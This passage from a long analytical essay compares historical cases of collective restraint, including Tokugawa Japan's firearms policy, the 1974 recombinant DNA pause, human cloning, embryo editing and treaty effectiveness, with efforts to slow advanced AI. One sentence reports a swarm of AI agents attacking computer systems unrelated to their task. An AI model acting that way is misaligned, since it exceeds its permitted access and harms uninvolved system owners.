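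The shogunate also began to rearm at once. It lifted the ban on large ships in 1853, and in 1855 it planned to make 10,000 Western-style muskets. By 1861 its contractors had made 8,000, just as Western armies were replacing muskets with rifles. It then planned to produce 2,000 rifles on an American pattern. Hoya also describes an 1865 contest in the southern domain of Satsuma, where a matchlock master and his best pupils shot at a metal plate 200 yards away. Most of their shots missed, and the few that hit left faint white marks. An 11-year-old boy with an American rifle then sent every bullet halfway through the metal.

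The shogunate could not afford to rearm the country alone, so it had to let the lords arm themselves, which ended the restraint inside Japan as well. In 1866 the shogunate attacked one domain, Chōshū, and lost. A samurai who watched Chōshū's riflemen noted that they had no spears. Another domain, Satsuma, bought about 6,600 foreign guns through Nagasaki in 1867 and 1868. Satsuma and Chōshū overthrew the shogunate in 1868, and five years later the new government introduced conscription, which ended the samurai's role as the country's soldiers.

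### Only until outsiders arrive?

These events fit well with Bostrom's argument that selection would return at a higher level, among countries instead of individuals. The shoguns stopped the Japanese lords from competing, but they could not stop Britain, France and the United States, and competition among the lords resumed within a few years of Perry's visit.

But the restraint lasted for more than 200 years, even though outsiders could in principle have ended it at any moment. Japan had what Assadi calls defensive advantage. In the seventeenth century, no European power could have carried a large enough army across the world to conquer a country with so many soldiers and guns. Foreign engineers later removed this protection by developing steamships and better guns. The shogunate did nothing to cause this and had no control over when it happened.

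Japan also fared better than the theory might suggest. It had to give up its restraint, but no foreign power conquered it, and in 1905 it defeated Russia. It could buy modern weapons from several competing sellers and learn to copy them, and its opponents' large lead did not grow too fast for it to catch up. A country that had limited the copying of digital minds might not get the fifteen years Japan had to change its policy.

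### What the peace cost

Japan's lords fought one another for more than a century before 1615. From then until the 1860s, the country had no serious civil war apart from the rebellion of 1637–38. Peace brought enormous benefits, including to ordinary villagers, who no longer had to defend themselves against raiders and hostile neighbours.

In return, the Japanese lost much of their freedom. Nobody could travel abroad or practise Christianity, and informers earned 100 pieces of silver for betraying a senior priest. The authorities could execute a whole village for a fight over water. The lords' families lived as hostages, and a peasant's son had little chance of becoming a warrior the way Hideyoshi had.

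The hostages and the limits on castles directly prevented war between lords, and control over trade helped by keeping foreign guns away from them. Other measures probably did little to keep the peace, such as the shogunate's execution of a fisherman who had been living in Siam. A government with the power to stop an arms race could also use that power for other purposes, and a worldwide authority would raise this danger on a much larger scale.

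It is also hard to tell how much the restrictions, rather than other causes, slowed innovation. Innovation in weapons and ocean-going ships clearly suffered. Some other industries advanced, and when imports became too expensive in the eighteenth century, the government encouraged people to produce silk and ginseng at home. Perrin claimed that Japan had shown a country could be prosperous and civilised without economic growth. Watt, who enjoyed Perrin's book, could not see how Japan's story proved this.

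### How much one country can show

Watt also doubted that a long peace in a closed feudal society could settle whether people can control technology in general. Later critics weakened Perrin's case further by showing that Japan never gave up the gun. Its rulers halted the development of firearms and stopped people from using them on each other, which is a smaller achievement but still impressive.

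Ieyasu defeated the Japanese lords in battle and then imposed the rules on them, so the case provides little evidence about whether equal rivals could negotiate such a peace. Having a central ruler did not guarantee peace either. Japan had two earlier shogunates, and the second lost control of its lords so completely that the long civil wars followed. The Tokugawa shogunate was the most successful of the three, so judging single authorities by it alone gives too favorable a picture.

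Even the Tokugawa shogunate left its old enemies in place. The lords of Satsuma and Chōshū were on the losing side in 1600 but kept large domains and their own soldiers. Perry's arrival gave them an opportunity, but the shogunate was already short of money and struggling with armed gangs, and it might eventually have fallen to them without foreign pressure.

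## Human cloning, embryo editing and advanced AI

The Tokugawa shoguns could restrict firearms because they ruled everyone in Japan who might have used them. No single authority governs the world's laboratories, yet biologists have refrained from cloning people and, with one known exception, from editing the genes of children before birth. Attempts to slow advanced AI, which might produce minds unlike any that exist, have achieved much less.

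### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The plan alarmed colleagues, and he dropped it. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they did not naturally have, or that would splice genes from animal viruses into them.

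As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria, such as a strain that could grow only on nutrients unavailable outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, then relaxed them from 1979 as the experiments proved safer than many had feared.

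The scientists gave up little by complying. Only a few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public money, and the pause lasted seven months. The pause also did not bind governments. Soviet biologists came to Asilomar while their leaders were secretly expanding the country's biological weapons programme, whose scientists later made antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

### Nobody has cloned a person

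In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. She was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Dozens of countries banned the cloning of people, and the Council of Europe opened a treaty against it for signature the following year.

A worldwide treaty on human cloning failed even though almost every government opposed cloning babies. The United States and its allies on the issue also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research, which Britain, China and others would not accept. In 2005 the UN General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

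More than twenty years later, there is still no credible evidence of a cloned human. A company linked to a religious group that believes aliens created humanity said in 2002 that it had cloned a baby girl, but never offered proof. The United States has no federal law against cloning a person, though several states do, so legal bans can't be the whole explanation.

Cloning primates is also very wasteful. In 2018, scientists in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. Using cells from a fetus, they had put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy infants. With cells from an adult, which anyone copying a living person would need, they used 181 embryos and 42 surrogates, and the two infants born died soon afterwards.

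### He Jiankui's edited babies

Embryo editing became practical after 2012, when scientists introduced CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for changing DNA. Changes made to an early embryo can pass to all later generations. At an international summit in December 2015, the organisers said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed on its use.

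In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, nevertheless announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to disable CCR5, a gene that makes a protein HIV uses to enter cells. A third child with edited genes was born the next year. The fathers had HIV, but clinics could already prevent them from infecting their children by washing the sperm, so the babies had no medical need for the edit. His own data showed that he had not reproduced the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and that the edits probably differed from cell to cell.

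Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents and practised medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. China had guidelines against what he did but no specific criminal penalty. In 2021 it made implanting an edited or cloned human embryo a crime. He left prison in 2022 and returned to research.

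A survey published in 2020 found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, and that none expressly allowed them. In the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for clinical trials of such pregnancies.

Investors have become interested all the same. In 2025 the company Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Its backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio are working towards the same goal. Preventive says it will not start a pregnancy until research shows the technique is safe, but it has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Three professional bodies for gene and cell therapy responded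 to the new interest in 2025 by calling for a ten-year moratorium.

### Rules or weak demand?

Cloning has become a business where customers want it and can tolerate failures. An American company clones dogs for about $50,000, and polo players ride clones of champion ponies. Few people want a cloned child, who would be a younger genetic twin of someone else and take as long as any other child to grow up. A government that cloned its best scientists would have to wait 25 years for the clones to grow up and train, and they might not be interested in science.

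Embryo editing has a strong competitor. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos made by IVF, test them, and implant one that is free of it. If each embryo has a 1 in 4 chance of inheriting the disease, the chance that at least one of five is free of it is

1 − (1/4)^5 = 99.9 per cent

Even when each embryo has a 1 in 2 risk, the figure is 97 per cent. Editing is necessary only in rare cases, such as when both parents have cystic fibrosis, so every embryo would inherit it.

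Weak demand is therefore probably the main reason for the restraint, helped by a widespread feeling that experimenting on a future child is wrong. The rules also contributed, because He Jiankui's prison sentence showed other scientists what they could lose, and the bans make it hard to recruit patients, doctors and investors. But the rules have not yet been tested by large numbers of people who badly want to break them. If editing could safely make children healthier or cleverer than screening can, many parents would want it, and some governments might encourage them. The new companies are counting on something like this happening.

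The norm against embryo editing could also survive a violation, since He Jiankui's experiment produced only three children. One forbidden copy of a digital mind could be copied millions of times before a court heard the case.

### Calls to slow AI

There is clearly demand for advanced AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, believes the technology could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He also believes it could cause a catastrophe, and some other developers hold both views too.

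In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be verifiable and to include all the important developers, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No laboratory paused, and Musk started his own AI company a few months later.

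Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying AI's dangers on that year's models to studying human psychology on bacteria. The Asilomar scientists knew which experiments worried them and needed a few months to agree on precautions. The 2023 letter listed research that laboratories should do during the pause, but nobody could say when AI would be safe enough for the pause to end.

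The institute's next major appeal, in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. The ban would have no time limit and would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, and people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

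*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. It said that each company and each country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a pause possible, but they did not ask for a pause itself.

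Amodei's September essay took up their phrase. He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to help build its successors and because, that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all publicly agreed the same day (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, had dissented two days earlier.

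### What a treaty might say

The most detailed proposal for an international ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon. Its draft agreement of November 2025 starts with a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed, and monitor those above 10^22.

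To check compliance, members would track advanced chips from the factory onwards and find those already in use. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a registered facility that inspectors could monitor. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second. Running at 40 per cent of that speed, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the ceiling, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for getting around the limit.

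But researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer calculations, so a fixed ceiling would allow steadily more powerful systems. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect. The research ban is much harder to police, because the evidence may be a few pages of mathematics. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force against computing facilities, including those of countries that had never joined. The institute acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this.

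The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published a different plan in July 2026. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project explains how the group would try to get a deal. The United States would first pause its own AI research, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind, while trying to slow China down by other means. The offer of restraint would come with a threat to withdraw it, and Barrett's work suggests that such a threat can sustain an agreement between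 two powers.

### Washington and Beijing

Talks between the United States and China have not come close to producing a limit of this kind. The two countries agreed in 2023 to hold talks on AI, according to a Chinese state television timeline reproduced in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (陈, 2026). Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

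During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Donald Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that the two countries also expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. The dialogue does not commit either country to slowing development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

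After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) mentions an agreement on minimum guardrails but does not say what they are. It adds that the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

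A channel for incidents could stop an accident from becoming a crisis, as the hotline between Washington and Moscow was meant to do. It would be useful even if the United States and China built AI as fast as they could. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

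### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. He calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

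The AI Futures Project put the announcement into its model of AI progress. Lifland reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6 per cent of the delay, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The gap probably exists mainly because Anthropic delayed one stage of the work while its research continued. Better methods discovered in December can go into the model that starts training in January, so the company recovers most of the lost time.

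Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help develop more capable ones. This could have more effect, because the wait recurs with every new model. Lifland's group estimates that, if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait, the minimum Amodei wants the law to require, by about four months. In September, Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two. The delays are short because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

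If a company stopped all its work while its nearest rival kept its pace, the first dangerous system would be delayed by at most the company's lead or the length of the stop, whichever is shorter. A company ten weeks ahead that stopped for a year would delay the danger by ten weeks and lose its lead. For the United States as a whole, the relevant lead is the one over China, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably requires international coordination.

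The formula assumes that the rival would make the same progress alone, which may be too pessimistic. Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American models and might steal American methods. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a slower American frontier would give them less to copy.

Delay was also only part of what Anthropic was trying to achieve. Six weeks of security work could make the next model safer even if it arrived at almost the same time. Amodei also expects good practices to spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. This could work for practices that help a company hire people or win customers. A company that halted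 for a long time would lose recruits and customers, so its rivals would have little reason to follow.

Amodei rejects a general halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85, when the only sensible thing is to stop.

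### Technologies people have turned down

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks people give up on stopping AI too easily. In her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she disputes the common assumption that someone will always build a technology that looks valuable. Her counterexamples include human cloning and the genetic modification of people. Countries have barely pursued either, though they might gain from doing so and no worldwide treaty forbids it. She also notes that American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus for about three decades, while the bacterium killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide.

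AI Impacts has since studied what it calls resisted technological temptations. Its cases include nuclear power, vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose, and geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet). Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might cost a few billion dollars a year. Dozens of governments could afford that, but none has sprayed enough to affect the climate.

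These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever is profitable. They are weaker evidence about AI, because few of the technologies would have given one country power over another. If a country cools the planet, its rivals get the cooler weather too, and delaying a vaccine doesn't expose a country to conquest. Nuclear power did offer cheap energy to countries that persisted with it, and restraint there was uneven. Its share of the world's electricity has fallen by about half since the mid-1990s, but France still gets roughly two-thirds of its electricity from reactors and China is building many more. The atomic bomb is the one technology with military importance comparable to AI's, and the great powers all built it.

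Grace's better argument is that a country may not gain from winning a race if the prize could destroy it. Suppose two powers can each hold back or race to build superintelligence. Winning safely is worth 10, losing is worth 2, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. If both hold back, each gets 8. If only one races, the chance of a catastrophe is 30 per cent. If both race, they take fewer precautions, the chance rises to 50 per cent, and each is equally likely to win. The table shows the average payoff to one power.

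| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 8 | 1.4 |
| **Race** | 7 | 3 |

In the earlier example of two powers deciding whether to limit copying, each did better by competing whatever the other did. Here, a power that expects the other to hold back does better by holding back too, so it doesn't need the threat of punishment to keep its word. But a power that expects the other to race will still race, because it gets 3 by racing and only 1.4 by holding back. Restraint therefore depends on each power trusting the other to hold back, and verification can provide some of that trust.

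This changes if the powers think the danger is small. If they put the chance of catastrophe from one power racing alone below 20 per cent, racing against a rival that holds back is worth more than 8, and each power is again tempted to cheat. Grace and Lifland think the danger is large, while Amodei thinks developers can make it very small, and this is much of why they disagree about stopping. A government that shares Amodei's confidence but not his caution has a strong incentive to race.

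Copying digital minds would be a harder case for Grace than superintelligence, because a single extra copy is unlikely to destroy whoever makes it.

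## What separates restraint that held from restraint that failed

Restraint has lasted for centuries in a Swiss village and has barely begun among companies building advanced AI. The table below compares the cases. Its second column includes only the parties whose refusal could have wrecked the arrangement.

| Case | Parties that mattered | Gain from cheating | Visibility of cheating | Substitutes | Enforcement | How long it held |
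|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grazing in Törbel | The village's families | Small | High | None | Fines | Since 1517 |
| Fur seals | 4 countries | Large before payments | High | A share of the skins | Ship seizures, closed markets | 1911–41, 1957–84 |
| Commercial whaling | A few whaling countries | Large while whales were plentiful | Low on factory ships | Other oils and meat | American trade threats | Quotas failed; moratorium since 1986, with 3 countries still whaling |
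| Births in China | 1 government | Large for many parents | High | None | Fines, coerced abortions | About 50 years |
| CFCs | A few producers, then every country | Small | High, but slow to trace | Good | Trade bans | Since 1987 |
| Greenhouse gases | All large emitters | Large | High | Improving | Almost none | Little restraint so far |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Dozens of capable countries | Large for threatened states | Medium | An ally's protection | Inspections, pressure from allies | Since 1968, with 4 exceptions |
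| Size of the superpowers' arsenals | 2 countries | Small | High for missiles | None | Threat to rebuild | 1972–2026, with gaps |
| Use of nuclear weapons | 9 countries today | Small against a nuclear rival | Total | Ordinary weapons | Retaliation | Since 1945 |
| Biological weapons | Nearly every state | Small for most | Very low | Nuclear weapons | Almost none | Since 1975, with a huge Soviet violation |
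| Chemical weapons | Nearly every state | Small for most | High only at declared sites | Other weapons | Inspections, mild penalties | Since 1997, with violations |
| Atlantic slave trade | Britain and about 6 others | Large | Medium | Paid labour | The British navy | Ended in 1867 after 60 years of effort |
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | 1 ruler | Large for a lord planning war | Medium | None | Hostages, loss of land | Over 200 years |
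| Cloning and editing people | A few laboratories | Small | High after a birth | Embryo screening | Prison, lost funding | Since 1997, with 3 edited children |
| Advanced AI | 2 countries, a few companies | Very large | Low for research | None | None | A six-week delay at one company |

### Which factors track success

The best predictor of whether restraint held is how much the parties stood to gain by cheating. Most had little to gain in the cases of CFCs, human cloning and germ weapons, and most of them held back. When the gain was large, restraint usually required a payment, a powerful ally's protection or someone strong enough to impose it. In the table, no group of roughly equal states held back for decades from something they all badly wanted unless they were compensated or feared retaliation.

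This pattern is partly hindsight. It is easy to call the gain from cloning a person small when nobody seems to have tried it. Some evidence is independent of the outcomes, such as the price of CFC substitutes or the success of embryo screening, but nobody rated these gains before knowing how the cases turned out.

Others can punish cheating only if they can see it, but seeing it doesn't guarantee that they will. Canada's rising emissions were public, and it left the Kyoto Protocol without a penalty. Restraint doesn't always depend on verification either, since most states appear to have kept the ban on biological weapons even though almost nobody could check. Nuclear weapons are the best example of rivals holding back when the stakes are enormous. Everyone would see an attack, and a response could come within the hour.

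Barrett's model predicts that small groups will cooperate more easily, and the case of the four sealing countries fits that prediction. The ozone treaty doesn't, because it grew to include every country and still worked. Having only two parties doesn't guarantee success either, as the end of New START showed.

Strong enforcement helped in most of the successes, though China's government punished people severely with modest effect. Substitutes helped when they provided what people would otherwise have cheated to get.

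Fifteen cases are too few to show how much each factor matters on its own. The fur seal treaty, for example, combined few members, easy monitoring, payments and trade bans, and any one of these might have been enough.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

In 2022 the legal scholar Steven Hoffman and his colleagues published the first attempt to combine the statistical research on whether treaties work. They went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects in numbers, as Hoffman describes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of those gave enough detail to combine, as his co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

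The studies measured very different things, from torture to trade. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic by dividing the estimated effect by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. They then looked for an average effect in each of six policy areas.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. They report no significant effect in the other five areas: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. Some treaties may have done harm. For example, child labour increased among countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

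The team also compared four features that negotiators can choose to include: sharing information, monitoring members, hearing complaints, and enforcing the rules through penalties such as fines or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Trade and finance treaties worked equally well with or without it. Treaties negotiated by smaller groups also tended to do better, perhaps because larger groups water down the text until everyone can accept it.

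The evidence for enforcement is weaker than it sounds. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement provisions, as did two of the five environmental ones. None of the other 28 treaties did. So outside trade and finance, the finding rests on two environmental treaties, and anything else those two had in common could explain it. The sample had no security treaty with enforcement, which is the kind of treaty a limit on copying minds would probably most resemble.

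Penalties also differ in strength, which a yes-or-no label doesn't show. According to Insurance Journal (2015), Greece was briefly shut out of the UN's carbon trading in 2008 for failing to set up a system to track its emissions. The Kyoto Protocol allowed such suspensions, but its penalties were far weaker than the Montreal Protocol's trade bans.

Negotiators also can't simply add enforcement to any treaty. According to Newswise, the economist Marco Battaglini studied 31 environmental agreements signed between 1976 and 2001. In his theory, the size of the penalty affects whether voters prefer a greener or a browner party at the next election, so politicians in office improve their chances of re-election by negotiating a weak treaty. Governments may accept strong penalties mainly where they expect to comply anyway, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is.

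### What the studies could not measure

Hoffman's team could only combine existing studies. Its analysis included five environmental treaties, while *How environmental treaties contribute to global health governance* describes a database of 2,280. *Exploring the Universe of UN Human Rights Agreements* finds that the literature on those agreements also gives an unrepresentative picture of them.

*International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016) set out the plan for the review in advance and limited it to studies that measured outcomes numerically. This favours treaties on subjects with plenty of yearly data. A treaty's effect is also easier to measure when some countries stay out, because researchers can compare them with the members. Every country eventually joined the ozone treaty, so researchers could no longer make that comparison.

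"Intended effect" was also loosely defined. The plan did not name particular outcomes in advance and treated every outcome as equally important, so a treaty could be credited with something it was not written to do. Poirier and Hoffman list less child labour and easier migration among the largest intended effects of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, whose main purpose was to lower trade barriers. Here "intended" seems to mean something closer to "desirable".

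A Z-statistic also doesn't measure how much good a treaty did. An effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 gives a Z of 2, while an effect of 10 with a standard error of 10 gives a Z of 1. The smaller effect has the higher Z because it is estimated more precisely.

Governments choose which treaties to join, and a country may join because it was about to change its behaviour anyway. The underlying studies had to deal with this problem, which *Experimentally Testing Effectiveness Human Rights Treaties* considers perhaps the hardest to overcome. It might explain why Hoffman's team found the largest effects around signing, smaller ones at ratification and none when treaties came into force. The team suggests instead that the negotiations themselves change what governments do. IPCC (2007), the UN climate panel's review of the research, likewise noted a dispute over whether agreements change trends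 or only record what countries are already doing.

Chilton and Posner (2018) add in *Treaties and Human Rights* that ratifications and human rights records both tend to change slowly, so the two trends can look connected even if they are unrelated.

The review is good evidence that signing a treaty doesn't reliably change a country's behaviour, but much weaker evidence that treaties outside trade and finance usually fail. Poirier and Hoffman say that many of these treaties either did not work or have not been studied rigorously enough to show that they did.

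### A floor under corporate tax

Trade agreements may hold better than pollution agreements because members can retaliate against a violator. If one country raises its tariffs, its partners can raise theirs against that country alone, but nobody can stop a polluter from enjoying cleaner air. The global minimum corporate tax is a useful test of whether financial agreements share this advantage, because it was meant to stop countries from competing to lower their corporate tax rates.

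Countries attract multinational companies by offering them low taxes, which pushes other countries to lower theirs. In October 2021, 136 countries backed a plan to tax large multinationals at 15 per cent or more wherever they operate. The plan was meant to limit tax competition, not end it (OECD, 2021). *Global corporate tax deal gets support from 136 countries* (Horobin and Gottlieb, 2021) reports that the backers included every member of the G20, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which ran the talks. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka did not join at the time. Fibre2Fashion's *Major reform in global tax system finalised for digital age* puts the expected revenue at about $150 billion a year.

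The rules give countries little reason to tax below the minimum. Suppose a company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent. It pays $5 million there, $10 million less than the 15 per cent minimum requires. The host country can collect the missing $10 million through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the country where the company has its headquarters can. If neither does, other countries where the company operates can. The company pays $15 million in each case, so a host that doesn't collect the $10 million loses revenue without lowering the company's tax bill.

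Some countries known for low taxes now expect to profit from the global minimum corporate tax. The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that Ireland expects €5 billion from it in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect large windfalls, despite earlier fears that companies would leave.

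The United States, however, obtained an exemption. The Trump administration demanded one in early 2025, and Republicans in Congress threatened a "revenge tax" on foreign companies. The Group of Seven rich democracies agreed to the exemption in mid-2025 to get the threatened tax dropped, according to Accounting Times (2026). The wider group of 147 countries and jurisdictions accepted it on 5 January 2026.

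For financial years from 2026, American multinationals are exempt from the two global minimum tax rules that let other countries collect tax that a low-tax host country doesn't. Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* (2026) explains that a country can qualify its companies for the exemption if it already taxes their domestic and foreign income under an acceptable system. Only the United States has qualified so far. Host countries can still charge American companies their own domestic top-up taxes.

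If the company in the example is American and the host doesn't collect the missing $10 million, other countries can't use the two rules to collect it. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign income, but it follows different rules, so a low-tax country may again have a reason to undercut the floor for American companies. Ireland's forecast, made eleven months after the exemption, suggests that this has not ruined the system, since many of the largest companies there are American.

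Competition may also move from tax rates to subsidies. The January agreement lets companies claim certain tax incentives without triggering a top-up tax, up to 5.5 per cent of their payroll or of the depreciation of their buildings and equipment in a country, whichever is greater. A company with a payroll of $200 million in one country could keep $11 million a year. Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, asks whether such incentives will start another race.

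Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, prefer the side-by-side system to abandoning the tax, which seems right. The minimum tax suggests that financial agreements can work when members can remove the gain from cheating. But the members could not impose it on a country strong enough to punish them for trying. Britain had the same problem when it wanted to search American ships for slaves.

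### The limits of the historical record

Societies that collapse leave fewer records. Suppose 100 communities try to limit the use of a shared resource, and 30 succeed. If 90 per cent of the successes leave records but only 10 per cent of the failures do, historians will find 27 successes and seven failures, a success rate of about 80 per cent when the true rate was 30 per cent. People who quietly decide not to build something may also leave no record, which biases the evidence in the other direction. The worst failures could leave nobody to study them, so the survival of historians is poor evidence that such failures are unlikely.

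The cases are also not independent. The United States was involved in most of the modern ones, and the end of the Cold War affected nuclear, chemical and biological weapons at about the same time. Negotiators also copy one another. *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics* estimates that the United States' ratification of the UN climate convention in 1992 changed the chances that Russia and Mexico would join a separate treaty on desertification.

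Statisticians have a simple formula for how much this matters. If n cases all have the same correlation r with one another, they are worth only as much as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent cases when estimating an average. With 15 cases and a correlation of 0.3, the answer is about three. Nobody knows the true correlation between the cases in the table, but even a moderate one leaves much less evidence than 15 rows suggest.

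The hardest problem is that a limit on copying minds would have no end date. For restraint to have a 50 per cent chance of lasting a million years, the risk of failure would have to average less than one in 1.4 million a year. Even if Törbel's grazing rule has never failed in the 509 years since 1517, that record can't show that the risk is low enough. A village with a 0.6 per cent risk of failure each year would have about a 5 per cent chance of lasting that long, and that risk is more than 8,000 times too high.

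The recent past may be especially misleading, according to Assadi, because technology is changing so quickly. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, which in his view makes them less competitive. He thinks such choices can survive partly because a practice that helps one country outgrow another may stop being useful before it has spread everywhere. If technological progress eventually slowed, competition would have much longer to eliminate countries that kept such restraints.

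## Whether future minds would find restraint easier or harder

People negotiated every agreement in the historical cases, and people can lie, change their minds or hand over to successors who never agreed to the terms. Digital minds might be able to prove their intentions to each other or bind themselves permanently, but they might also be better liars and have less to fear from war. How much these differences would matter depends on why agreements fail.

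### Why rational rivals miss good deals

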